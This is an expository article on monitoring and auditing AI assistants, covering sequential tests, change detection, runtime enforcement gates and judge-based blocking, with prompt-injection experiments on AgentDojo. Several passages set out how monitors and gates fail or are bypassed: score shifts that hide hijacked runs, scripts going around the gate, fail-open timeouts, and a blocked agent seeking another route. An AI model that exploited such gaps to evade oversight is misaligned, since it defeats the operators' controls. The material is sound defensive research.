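Auditors often search for failures instead of sampling cases at random, and they choose each case after seeing the previous result. When they do, the share of tested cases that fail doesn't indicate the assistant's overall failure rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows which claims such an audit can still test.

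The first testable claim is that the agent has no failure mode, meaning that its success rate is at least q in every subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of all cases. Suppose q is 90%, and an auditor suspects that the agent mishandles foreign invoices. The auditor draws foreign invoices at random and bets on a success rate of 70%, so each failure multiplies the score by 0.3/0.1 = 3 and each success by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. If the claim is true, the expected factor is at most 1 for every such subgroup, so the auditor can switch from foreign invoices to handwritten ones at any time and keep the score. If the true success rate is 70%, the score takes between 20 and 27 cases on average to reach 20. Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion after about 20 observations in their experiments.

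The draws within a subgroup must be random. An email that a tester wrote to break the assistant may not represent any subgroup of the required size.

The auditor makes a competing claim that, from some point within a budget of m cases, every subgroup they choose will have a success rate below q. A second e-process tests this claim, and the assistant passes this audit if the claim is rejected. Passing shows that the assistant has no failure mode only if the auditor's strategy is certain to find any that exists, and then only in the limit of a large budget. As with a zero failure rate, one convincing discovery refutes the claim of robustness, but a failed search confirms it only under a further assumption.

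An auditor who wants to estimate an average has to give up some freedom in choosing cases. *CELEUS* (2026) chooses cases at random from a fixed pool, with unequal probabilities that it may adjust after every result. It records each probability and gives less probable choices correspondingly more weight, which keeps the estimate unbiased. It also uses a cheap model to predict the results of the unexamined cases, and corrects those predictions using the examined ones. The method reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer labelled cases than the alternatives it was compared with.

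*CELEUS* is less suitable for rare failures because it widens its interval to allow for the pool being a sample. With a pool of 10,000 cases and half of a 5% error limit assigned to this correction, it adds 1.5 percentage points in each direction, which is more than the failure rate the firm wants to bound.

### Intervals for fairness

The firm may also want to know whether the assistant grants discounts equally often to two groups of customers. This requires measuring the difference between two acceptance rates, not a failure rate, and a number is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) build monitors that output an interval for such quantities after every observation. Their specification language covers sums, products and quotients of averages. The monitor computes an interval for each average and combines the intervals.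 In their experiments on bank loans and college admissions, each update took less than a millisecond.

Henzinger and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. A monitor is *pointwise sound* if, at each moment, its interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. It is *uniformly sound* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, all of its intervals contain the true value. The difference matters to anyone who watches the output continuously. In their example, a standard interval for the average of a fair coin is correct with probability 1 − δ after any given number of tosses, but with probability 1 it misses the true value at some time.

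One way to get uniform soundness is to divide δ over all future moments. For 1,000 independent yes-or-no decisions and δ = 5%, this widens the interval from ±4.3 to ±9.5 percentage points.

If the monitored value is constant, a uniformly sound monitor can also keep the overlap of all its intervals so far, which is often much narrower than the latest interval. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) advises against this if the value may drift, because old intervals may then exclude the current value.

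Fairness on average does not guarantee fairness in any particular run. Suppose the assistant picks one of two groups at random on its first day, and from then on grants 90% of that group's discount requests and 10% of the other's. Each group has the same chance of a discount before the pick, but the assistant is heavily biased afterward, whichever group it picked. Henzinger and colleagues therefore define fairness by the long-run averages of the actual sequence of decisions.

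### Averages that favour nearby events

A discounted average measures an agent's failure rate around a time t. It gives the event at t the most weight and reduces the weight by a fixed factor for each step away from t. It can include events before t, after t or both. It is less noisy than a single event and can show a week of frequent failures that a long-run average can hide. *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proves two limits on monitoring such averages.

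Some claims depend on future events. For example, a claim might be that a forward-looking average of scores between 0 and 1, in which each score has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, is above 0.5. No fixed delay guarantees an exact verdict, because the scores so far may leave the average so close to 0.5 that later scores decide the answer. If the firm accepts an error of one percentage point around the threshold, a monitor can always decide after 37 further events.

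The other limit comes from chance. Suppose the firm wants the average of the assistant's underlying failure probabilities, not of the failures that happened to occur. An ordinary average becomes more precise with more data, but a discounted one eventually stops improving because later events get almost no weight. At 95% confidence, the pointwise interval for the example never becomes narrower than ±31 percentage points. A discount factor closer to 1 allows a more precise estimate but makes the average respond more slowly. The limit is ±10 points with a factor of 0.99 and ±3 with 0.999. Cano and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, no other method can guarantee narrower intervals without further assumptions.

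### When runs depend on one another

An assistant that keeps notes, or whose earlier emails change what customers write next, does not produce independent runs. Let pᵢ be the probability that run i contains a violation, given everything that happened in the earlier runs. These probabilities may change in any way, but the firm can still bound their average so far. For clean runs, the argument takes four steps:

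1. Start a score at 1. Multiply it by 1/(1 − pᵢ) if run i is clean, and set it to 0 if run i contains a violation. Nobody can compute this score, but its expected factor is (1 − pᵢ) · 1/(1 − pᵢ) = 1, so it is a test martingale.
2. By Ville's inequality, the score stays below 20 forever with probability at least 95%.
3. After n clean runs, the score is 1 divided by the product of all the factors (1 − pᵢ). If p̄ is the average of the pᵢ, that product is at most (1 − p̄)ⁿ, because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean.
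4. So if the score is below 20, (1 − p̄)ⁿ is above 5%. For n = 299, this means that p̄ is below 1%.

The 299 clean runs are therefore still evidence even without independence, but they now support a claim about the past. When violations occur, *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) provides approximate intervals for the same kind of moving average.

*Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) extends the idea from one rate to a whole distribution, such as the share of payments below each possible amount. The confidence band holds for all amounts and all times at once. It is widest around amounts where new observations keep falling into the gap between the nearest earlier ones. With independent data this happens rarely and the band shrinks steadily, but a sequence of payments designed to keep hitting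 the gap around one amount can make the band useless there forever. No method avoids this entirely when payments can depend on earlier ones in arbitrary ways.

The firm can no longer make any claim about the next run. If an assistant behaves perfectly for 299 runs and misbehaves on every run after that, its average failure rate just before the change is zero. Hultberg and colleagues note that the data generally contain too little information to estimate the distribution of any individual future observation.

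A long-run rate may not exist. Henzinger and colleagues describe a sequence that alternates between blocks of zeros and blocks of ones, each twice as long as the last. Its running average swings between about one third and two thirds forever.

Assuming that a long-run rate exists does not make every claim about it testable. *A criterion for hypothesis testing for stationary processes* (Ryabko, 2009) studies sequences whose probabilities do not change over time and whose observed frequencies settle at those probabilities. Its theorem implies that, under these assumptions alone, no test can refute "the long-run rate is at most 1%" with a controlled probability of error. For example, an assistant might alternate between good spells without violations and bad spells in which every run contains one, spending 1% of its time in bad spells. If the spells can be arbitrarily long, a thousand violations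 in a row may be a single bad spell of this assistant, whose long-run rate is only 1%. A million clean runs cannot confirm that the rate is below 1% either, because they may all belong to one good spell of an assistant with a higher rate. A single violation still refutes a rate of zero.

The missing assumption is a limit on how long the past can affect the system's behaviour. When part of the system's state is hidden, Henzinger and colleagues require a known bound on its mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which its starting point has little effect. They also assume that the system has settled into its long-run behaviour. With a bound of 10 steps, the interval after 1,000 decisions widens from ±4.3 points to ±41, and the monitor needs 90 times as many decisions to return to ±4.3. Nobody has such a bound for an assistant that keeps notes indefinitely. In tests, the firm can avoid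 the problem by starting every run from the same saved state and drawing the tasks independently at random. The result then applies to an assistant without accumulated notes.

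## What happens to the guarantees when the agent or its surroundings change?

Suppose a supplier updates the model behind the assistant, the payment service changes its interface, or the firm starts selling abroad and its customers write longer emails. Each of these changes the law of the assistant's traces. Verdicts about bad prefixes do not depend on that law, but guarantees based on earlier runs do:

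| Guarantee | What it assumes | After a change |
|---|---|---|
| "This prefix is bad" | An accurate log of the relevant events | Still true |
| "The risk of a violation is 14%", from a learned chain | The same transition probabilities | Describes the old agent |
| At most 5% false alarms, from an alarm at 1/α | Each normal step has at most a 1% chance of a flag | Fails if the judge now flags more normal steps |
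| At most 5% false alarms, from a calibrated threshold | New runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs | The true rate may be anything |
| "The failure rate is below 1%", from 299 clean runs | One fixed law | Describes the runs already seen |

Even the first guarantee needs some maintenance. If the payment service renames its call from "pay" to "transfer", a monitor that looks for "pay" will miss every unapproved payment.

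### A 5% threshold after the scores shift

Suppose the monitor gives each run a score and raises the alarm above 66.4. In normal runs, the highest score follows a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, so 5% of them cause a false alarm. In hijacked runs the mean is 75. If longer emails now raise or lower every score by the same amount, the rates change as follows:

| Shift in all scores | Normal runs with an alarm | Hijacked runs caught |
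|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 80% |
| 5 points up | 13% | 91% |
| 10 points up | 26% | 97% |
| 10 points down | 0.4% | 44% |

An upward shift causes more interruptions, so the owner will notice it. A downward shift is more dangerous because the monitor interrupts less often while missing more than half of the hijacked runs.

When the firm knows about a change in advance, it can recalibrate. The method of Sadhuka and colleagues requires at least 59 new successful runs for a limit of 5%, and the old threshold has no guarantee until the firm has collected them. But many changes happen without warning, so the firm also needs a way to detect them.

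### CUSUM

The steps of all runs can be treated as one long stream, in which the flag rate of the judge from the earlier example rises from its normal 1% to 5% at some unknown step and stays there. The likelihood ratio from that example is poorly suited to detecting this change because it shrinks while the flag rate is normal. After 1,000 normal steps, it has typically fallen to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. If the change happens then, the ratio takes about 670 steps to reach 20, compared with 73 if the change happens at the start.

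CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a procedure that E. S. Page published in 1954 and that avoids this problem. It uses the same factors, 5 for a flagged step and about 0.96 for an unflagged one, but starts again from 1 whenever the score has fallen below 1:

Mₙ = (factor for step n) · max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

The result is the largest likelihood ratio over all possible starting points of the change. With a threshold of 1,000, the alarm sounds if there are five flags within 32 steps, six within 72, or seven within 112, and so on.

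The *average run length* of such an alarm is the expected number of steps until a false alarm if nothing ever changes. The *detection delay* is the expected number of steps from the change to the alarm, usually for the worst-case time of change and the worst-case history before it. A threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 steps. After the change, the logarithm of the score grows by about 0.0413 per step, so the delay is roughly ln(1,000)/0.0413 ≈ 167 steps.

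If flags are independent and their rate is exactly 1%, the true average run length is about 70,000 steps, far above the guaranteed 1,000. Under those conditions, a threshold of 19 would give an average run length of about 1,000 and cut the delay to about 60 steps. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) note in *E-detectors* that when both distributions are known and the threshold is set this precisely, no other procedure with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay. But a firm that lowers the threshold is relying on independence and the exact rate, while the guarantee of 1,000 requires only that each normal step has at most a 1% chance of a flag, whatever happened before.

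### Why the bound holds

An e-process tracks one gambler's money. To detect a change that may begin at any time, we can instead track the combined money of many gamblers, where a new one joins at every step with 1 euro and bets on a change beginning at that step. After n steps the gamblers have brought n euros in total, and at fair odds their expected total is at most n euros. Shin and colleagues call a nonnegative score an *e-detector* if, as long as nothing has changed, its expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of steps taken by then.

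The bound on false alarms follows in two steps:

1. When the alarm sounds, the score is at least 1,000, so its expected value at that moment is at least 1,000.
2. By the definition, this expected value is at most the expected number of steps until the alarm, which is therefore at least 1,000.

CUSUM keeps only the richest gambler's money, which never exceeds the total, so the same bound covers it.

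The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, which helps when the firm does not know how large the change will be. The firm could average detectors tuned to flag rates of 2%, 5% and 20%. If only the 5% detector grows, it has to reach 3,000 to bring the average to 1,000, which takes about 27 more steps than reaching 1,000 alone. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown.

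### Which changes can be detected

The theorem on testable claims in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* has a second half about changes. It assumes that observations are independent, with one law before the change and another after it. For a chosen number γ, the alarm must meet two conditions while nothing has changed:

- The average run length is at least γ.
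- For every n, the probability of an alarm within the first n steps is at most n/γ.

A class of changes is detectable if, for each possible new law, the worst-case delay becomes negligible compared with γ as γ grows. By the theorem, a class is detectable exactly when the claim "nothing has changed" is testable by the criterion in the first half. Whenever detection is possible, the delay need only grow with the logarithm of γ. In the flag example, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only about doubles the estimated delay, from 167 steps to 335.

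The second condition is needed because an average can hide many early false alarms. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives the example of an alarm that sounds at step 1 or step 7 with equal probability, regardless of the data. Its average run length is 4, but it sounds at step 1 half of the time, and the second condition allows a probability of only 1/4 at that step. Every alarm based on an e-detector meets this condition.

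Judged by the average alone, an alarm can even appear to detect a change that no test can reliably detect. Suppose each observation is an infinite row of zeros and ones. Before the change, one unknown column always contains a 1, and every entry in the other columns is a coin toss. After the change, every entry in every column is a coin toss. No test can reliably detect this, because in any finite record some of the infinitely many columns contain only ones by chance.

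Suppose an alarm picks a column at random and sounds at the first 0 in it, or after 100,000 steps if there is none. It has a 1% chance of picking the special column, where it waits the full 100,000 steps, and otherwise it sounds after two steps on average. This alarm nearly always sounds within a few steps, whether or not anything has changed. Yet its figures look excellent, because its average run length is about 1,002 steps and its delay after a change is at most two.

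### Testing whether new data resemble the calibration data

CUSUM needs some description of normal behaviour, such as the 1% flag rate. A *conformal test martingale* needs only a collection of earlier cases and tests whether new ones are exchangeable with them. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe the method, which for the firm's emails would work like this:

1. Give each email a score for how strange it is, for example its distance from typical invoices.
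2. For each new email, compute its p-value, the share of all scores so far, including its own, that are at least as high. Break ties at random.
3. If the emails are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bet on low p-values multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p, which is 1 on average.
4. Sound the alarm when the money reaches 20, which again limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%.

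If the firm has a large collection of old emails and every new email scores in the upper half, the money typically passes 20 after about 14 new emails. Prinster and colleagues' strategy also bets on high p-values and sometimes does not bet.

Such an alarm can sound even when nothing is wrong with the assistant. If the firm gains many new customers who write ordinary invoices in a slightly different format, exchangeability fails, but the assistant may still cope well. Prinster and colleagues therefore add weights that adjust for mild changes in the inputs. Their monitor is designed to sound the alarm only if the inputs become too unlike the old ones to adjust for, or if the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes. A second martingale that tracks only the inputs helps an operator distinguish these two cases. In their experiments on real datasets, the method performed better than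 existing ones.

The absence of an alarm does not prove that nothing has changed, either. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) notes that exchangeable data always give evenly spread p-values, but data that are not exchangeable can give them too. For example, if the strangeness score measures only length, fraudulent invoices of ordinary length have no effect on it. In systems that keep learning, an alarm can also occur without any change in the outside world. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) notes that when a monitor shares its scores with a model that adapts, successive scores can depend on one another, which breaks exchangeability.

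### A test on safety classifiers

Judges also need monitoring. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, nobody can tell from its output until somebody labels new examples. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested whether a monitor can detect a shift from the classifier's scores alone. The monitor compared the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference distribution and raised an alarm if the largest gap between the two was too big. The experiment covered four classifiers and five kinds of shift across 800 simulated streams.

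The monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts while raising no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 steps. These shifts were easy to detect because the reference prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful. Leong notes that the test measures whether the monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss in accuracy.

The monitor's threshold was also sensitive to shifts. When Leong did not recalibrate it on representative traffic, the monitor's false-alarm rate on mixed traffic resembling real use was 5.4 times as high as on the original data. On unchanged streams, the rate was between 2% and 9.5% depending on the classifier, compared with 0% to 1% for a martingale that needed no separate threshold for each classifier.

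Adjusting to a shift was harder than detecting it. Leong tried weights similar in purpose to those of Prinster and colleagues, but for three of the four classifiers the weighting failed without an error message. The program that estimated the weights could separate old data from new perfectly, so every old example got the minimum weight. Reducing the data to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights helped for one kind of shift, the only one on which Leong measured the improvement.

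### Monitors that allow for drift

Some monitors avoid the problem by testing a claim that remains meaningful while the data change. Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, monitor programs that follow an object through a video. Their null hypothesis is that each frame's expected tracking quality, given everything before it, is at least a tolerance ε. The false-alarm guarantee holds however the lighting and background change, as long as this expected quality stays at or above ε.

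Each frame with quality M multiplies the score by 1 + λ(ε − M), where λ is the size of the bet. The monitor sets λ from recent frames. One of its two betting rules sets λ to zero when those frames' average quality is above ε, so the score stays constant during good periods instead of shrinking as the likelihood ratio did. Monroy Muñoz and colleagues tested two tracking programs on 50 videos from each of four collections and report controlled false alarms and short delays. However, the best version of the monitor requires someone to mark the object's true position in each frame. The other versions use the tracker's own confidence, so their guarantee covers only that confidence, which can stay high after the tracker has lost the object.

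A monitor can also correct for drift if it is given the effect of each event on the quantity of interest. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) considers a bank whose loans affect the credit scores of two groups. Suppose a repayment raises a customer's score by 1 point and a default lowers it by 1. In a group of 1,000 people, each event then moves the average by 0.001. If there have been 30 repayments and 10 defaults since an applicant's score was recorded, adding 0.02 to that score gives an unbiased estimate of the current average. The monitor can therefore keep using old observations, and it doesn't need information about how the bank chooses its customers or who is likely to repay. In simulations of lending and of allocating inspectors to sites, it produced close estimates of the current gap between groups. The guarantee fails if the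 assumed effects are wrong, for example if a default actually lowers a score by 5 points.

### What past data cannot exclude

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) give a simple proof in *Algorithmic Fairness* that bounding long-run behaviour requires some assumption about change. Their example is a coin that always lands tails until step k and heads afterwards, where k may be any number or infinity. After a million tails, the coin may still switch to heads or may never switch, so the long-run share of heads may be 1 or 0. A monitor can report the share so far exactly, but no monitor can bound the long-run share. For the same reason, the assistant's clean record cannot rule out that it will behave differently later, or that it behaves differently when unobserved.

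Continued monitoring can limit how long a visible change of this kind goes unnoticed, but it cannot predict one. How useful this is depends on what the assistant can do during the delay. If it makes one payment every 20 steps, about eight payments leave the account in the 167 steps before the CUSUM alarm. The threshold of 19 would reduce that to about three, but it would cause a false alarm about every 1,000 steps. Even the shorter delay is too long if the payments cannot be recovered. Either delay may be acceptable for drafts that the firm sends only in the evening, because somebody can still correct them.

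## Can a monitor prevent a violation or only report it?

A monitor can prevent a violation only if it acts before the tool does. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) distinguishes three roles for a monitor. In runtime verification, it only reports violations. In runtime adaptation, it reacts after a violation to limit the damage, as when a firm asks its bank to recall a payment. In runtime enforcement, it stands between the system and the outside world and changes what the system does before a violation can happen.

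Researchers usually require such an enforcer to be *sound*, meaning that the runs it lets through never violate the property, and *transparent*, meaning that it leaves compliant runs unchanged. The difficulty is meeting both requirements at once, since an enforcer of the approval rule could be sound just by refusing every payment, or transparent just by allowing every payment.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

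In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a monitor can enforce if its only power is to terminate a program before its next step. He showed that it can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

- The monitor sees a single run, so its decision cannot depend on what happens in other runs. This excludes the isolation rule.
- The run may end at any moment. If a prefix would be unacceptable as a complete run, the monitor has to prevent that prefix, even if later events could have put things right.
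- The monitor can reject a run only after finitely many steps.

The second reason excludes the confirmation rule. Just after pay(17), the payment has no confirmation, and a run that ended there would violate the rule. The monitor would therefore have to prevent every payment, including those the service was about to confirm. Schneider gives a similar example from online trade. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

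Such a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties either. Schneider's example is the rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. Time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program, so the wait can still exceed the limit. If the limit is a number of execution steps, stopping the program also stops the count, so the monitor can enforce the rule.

This affects the firm's choice of deadline. A deadline in minutes expires even if the assistant stalls, which makes violations easier to detect but means no monitor can enforce the deadline. A monitor can enforce the ten-step deadline by freezing the assistant after the ninth step, but this does not produce a confirmation. If incoming emails count as steps, freezing the assistant does not stop the count, so the monitor cannot enforce this deadline either. If a run that ends without a confirmation counts as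 a violation, permanently freezing the assistant causes one.

### Holding actions back

In *Edit Automata*, Walker, Bauer and Ligatti (2003) studied more powerful monitors. An edit automaton can terminate a program, suppress one of the program's actions, or insert an action. It can also delay an action by suppressing it and inserting it later.

Suppose the assistant maintains customer records, and every change must eventually be followed by an entry in a change log. This is a liveness property, so a monitor that can only halt the assistant cannot enforce it. An edit automaton can:

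1. When the assistant changes a record, the monitor holds the change back and tells the assistant that it succeeded.
2. When the assistant writes the log entry, the monitor releases the change and the entry together, in their original order.
3. If the entry never comes, the record never changes, and the rule still holds.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) compares this technique to a database transaction and works out which properties it can enforce. Apart from one corner case, it can enforce a property exactly when the property is a *renewal property*, a program can check it on any finite run, and a run with no events satisfies it. A property is a renewal property if an infinite run satisfies it exactly when infinitely many of the run's prefixes would satisfy it as complete runs. All safety properties are renewal properties,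 and so are some liveness properties, such as the one about the change log.

The confirmation rule qualifies only if payments don't overlap. Suppose the assistant always makes the next payment before the previous one is confirmed:

pay(1) · pay(2) · confirm(1) · pay(3) · confirm(2) · pay(4) · confirm(3) · …

Every payment is eventually confirmed, but at least one confirmation is always outstanding. A monitor that waits until nothing is outstanding would never release anything, even though the run is compliant. Ligatti and colleagues use the same pattern to show that "every resource that a program opens is eventually closed" is not a renewal property.

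### Why payments cannot be held back

Even with one payment at a time, the technique fails for the assistant, because the payment service must receive pay(17) before it can confirm it. The monitor therefore can't hold the payment back until the confirmation arrives, and once it releases the payment, the money is gone whether or not a confirmation follows.

Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it. They also note that some actions have a different effect if delayed, and that a monitor may be unable to insert an action because it lacks a secret key. For example, it cannot supply the owner's approval if approvals need the owner's signature.

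Holding back still works for anything that stays under the firm's control, such as drafts, changes to a copy of a document, or a batch of emails that goes out in the evening. It fails for the calls that most need prevention, those with permanent effects outside the firm.

### What a gate can enforce exactly

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) builds this irreversibility into its theory. A gate sees each action the agent proposes and must immediately allow it, block it or replace it. A blocked action has no effect, but an allowed one takes effect immediately and cannot be undone. For now, suppose the gate also gets correct answers to a fixed list of questions about each action, such as whether an email contains personal data.

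Under these assumptions, a gate can be sound and transparent for a property exactly when the property is a safety property that allows at least one trace and the gate can recognise the property's not-yet-bad prefixes.

If both conditions hold, a gate exists. It tracks the actions that have taken effect and blocks a proposed action exactly when adding it would create a bad prefix.

- The gate is sound because the effects never form a bad prefix, and every violation of a safety property has one. Even if the gate ends up blocking everything, the effects up to that point contain no violation.
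- It is transparent because a compliant run has no bad prefix, so the gate never blocks any part of it.

*If a sound and transparent gate exists, both conditions hold.* If the property were not a safety property, some trace would violate it without ever producing a bad prefix. For the confirmation rule, one such trace is pay(17) followed by mailbox searches forever. Suppose the agent proposes this trace one action at a time. At every step, the history, including the proposed action, could still belong to a compliant run in which the confirmation comes later. A transparent gate must allow the action in that compliant run, and the two runs are identical up to this point, so it must allow the action here too. The gate therefore allows the entire violating trace and is not sound.

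The second condition follows because the gate itself is a recogniser. Given any prefix one action at a time, the gate allows every action if the prefix is not yet bad and must intervene somewhere if it is bad.

Letting the gate make random choices does not help. If the gate must be transparent with probability 1, it allows each step of the violating trace with probability 1, and therefore the whole trace.

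Replacing an action doesn't make more properties enforceable either, but it can make enforcement less disruptive. When the assistant proposes an unapproved payment, the gate could replace it with a request for approval.

Which violations a gate can recognise depends on how much it can remember. Ray's gates have finitely many states, a few stored values, and a separate set of counters for each payment or recipient. This is enough to recognise violations of the approval rule, a daily limit per recipient, and the rule "send nothing after the user withdraws access".

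A firm with many such rules may also want to check whether each one can ever block anything, since a rule that can't is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every rule if rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. If counters only go up and a rule compares each one only with fixed limits, a program can answer it, and the problem is in PSPACE.

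### Attempts and effects

When the gate blocks an action, what the agent attempted differs from what happened. Suppose the assistant proposes pay(18) without approval and the gate blocks it. The owner then approves invoice 18, and the assistant proposes the payment again.

If the monitor reads attempts, the first proposal puts it permanently in the "violated" state. A gate that blocks whenever its monitor is in that state will block every later proposal. Ferrando calls this fail-stop behaviour and points out that it is not evidence that the later requests are unsafe. He recommends a recoverable gate, which checks only whether the current request is acceptable given what has actually happened. A separate audit monitor can record the blocked attempt. Resetting the monitor after each block is unsafe because it may also erase approvals or the record that the owner has withdrawn one.

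Ferrando lists four conditions under which a gate prevents every violation of a safety property:

1. Every effect passes through the gate.
2. The gate handles one action at a time, so the history it checks is still up to date when the action takes effect.
3. The action waits for the gate's decision, and the gate rejects every action that would create a bad prefix.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the gate, really does stop the action.

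The proof is by induction. Before the first effect, the history is not a bad prefix. A blocked action leaves the history unchanged, and an allowed action cannot turn it into a bad prefix, so the history never becomes one.

Each condition can fail in ordinary use. A script may contact the payment service directly instead of using the tool that the gate watches. Two payments checked at the same moment may each be within a daily limit but together exceed it. A monitor may lack the information it needs. Many systems let a call through if the monitor does not respond in time, which keeps the assistant working but breaks the fourth condition.

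Ferrando illustrates the third condition with a scripted test of 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe. One monitor checked approvals and timing, and another checked the content and destination of reports. Each let two unsafe calls through when used alone. Together they stopped all six and blocked no safe call.

### When the gate relies on a judge

No gate has an exact test for violations of the privacy rule. Gates have only a judge's score, and some compliant calls score higher than some violating ones. When a gate raises a false alarm, it blocks a compliant call. Ray calls this a false block.

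Suppose the judge rates each outgoing email low, medium or high, with these frequencies:

| Score | Share of violating emails | Share of compliant emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 2% |
| Medium | 25% | 18% |
| Low | 5% | 80% |

A gate that blocks only high-scoring emails misses 30% of violations and blocks 2% of compliant emails. If it also blocks medium-scoring emails, it misses only 5% of violations but blocks 20% of compliant emails. To miss only 1% of violations, it must also block a random four fifths of low-scoring emails, which raises the share of compliant emails blocked to 84%.

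A classical result of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson shows that a gate using these scores achieves the lowest possible rate of false blocks for each rate of misses if it first blocks the scores that are most common among violations relative to compliant calls. Ray's second theorem applies this result to gates. As long as the gate's decisions do not affect what the agent proposes, the judge's information determines the best possible trade-off between false blocks and misses, and additional software that uses only the same information cannot improve on it.

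More information can improve the trade-off if the judge uses it. Ray made 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user, and the instruction for the other came from a tool's output, which has no authority to give instructions. A judge that sees only the call cannot tell the two apart. When Ray added the source of the instruction, a judge based on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 116 pairs. A judge based on the 3B model from the same family did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108.

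### A risk limit that blocks everything

A firm can calibrate the gate's threshold on known violations, as it would for an alarm, so that the gate misses at most 5% of similar violations on average. With n examples, the method multiplies n + 1 by 5%, rounds down to a whole number k, and uses the k-th lowest score among the violations as the threshold. With fewer than 19 examples, k is zero, so no threshold meets the limit and the gate has to block everything.

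Ray tested 23 judges on short instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals. Ray calibrated on half the data at a time, which left only 17 or 18 violations for each calibration. With a 5% limit, all 23 judges blocked everything. This result doesn't measure the judges' quality, because with so few violations even a perfect judge would have had to block everything.

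With a 10% limit, the threshold was the lowest score of any violation in the calibration half, so a single violation that looked harmless could make the gate very strict. With Google's Gemma 2 9B as the judge, the gate missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the user tasks. The judges saw only a sentence or two without context, so a judge that can read the whole run may do better.

Longer runs need far more examples. The simplest way to keep the risk for a run of 20 calls below 5% is to limit misses to 0.25% per call, which takes at least 399 known violations. Calibrating on whole runs avoids this factor of 20, but the firm then needs complete runs that resemble future ones.

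### Blocking changes what the agent does next

An agent usually notices that a blocked call has failed and does something else, such as giving up, asking the owner, or looking for another way to reach the same goal. A firm can't learn how the agent will respond to a block by testing its gate on runs that were recorded without one.

Ray proves the point with two systems that behave identically until a gate intervenes. For example, suppose each of two assistants makes two proposals per run. The first proposal is a violation 10% of the time, and if it goes through, the second is always harmless. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so its scores can't distinguish violations from harmless proposals. The assistants differ only after a block, when assistant A proposes something harmless and assistant B tries another route that is a violation half the time.

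If the firm tolerates no violations, the gate has to block every first proposal, even though 90% of them are compliant. It can then allow the second proposal from assistant A, but it must also block the second from assistant B, which is compliant half the time. The gate therefore blocks an average of 0.9 compliant proposals per run with assistant A and 1.4 with assistant B. Records of ungated runs look the same for both assistants, so the firm cannot use them to determine which average to expect.

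If the firm did have a model of how the agent responds to blocking, it could calculate the best gate. Ray shows that for a finite model this calculation is a linear program, and that the best gate never needs to choose at random between more than two fixed strategies at the start of each run. In one small example, a blocked agent tries again, and the retry gets the same score whatever the first proposal scored. But the retry is a violation 60% of the time if the first proposal scored high and only 2% of the time if it scored low. With the risk of a violation limited to 5% per run, the best gate that remembers the first score blocks 0.55 compliant proposals on average. The best gate that uses only the current score and step blocks 0.86, and the best with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

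Nobody has such a model for a real agent, so the remaining option is to run the agent with the gate in place. Ray did this with an agent based on Qwen2.5 7B, using AgentDojo tasks in which some of the data contained malicious instructions. Each condition had 949 runs:

| | No gate | Gate with 7B judge | Gate with 3B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
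| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The gate with the 3B judge prevented most attacks, mainly because it blocked most actions. On the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and reduced the share of completed tasks from 26% to 16%. The gate with the 7B judge was much less disruptive, but its effect on attacks across all tasks could have been due to chance. The two gates also used different thresholds, so the comparison does not show that a smaller judge is safer.

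Ray then repeated 389 of the cases and compared them one by one. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, 29 succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking can steer an agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided.

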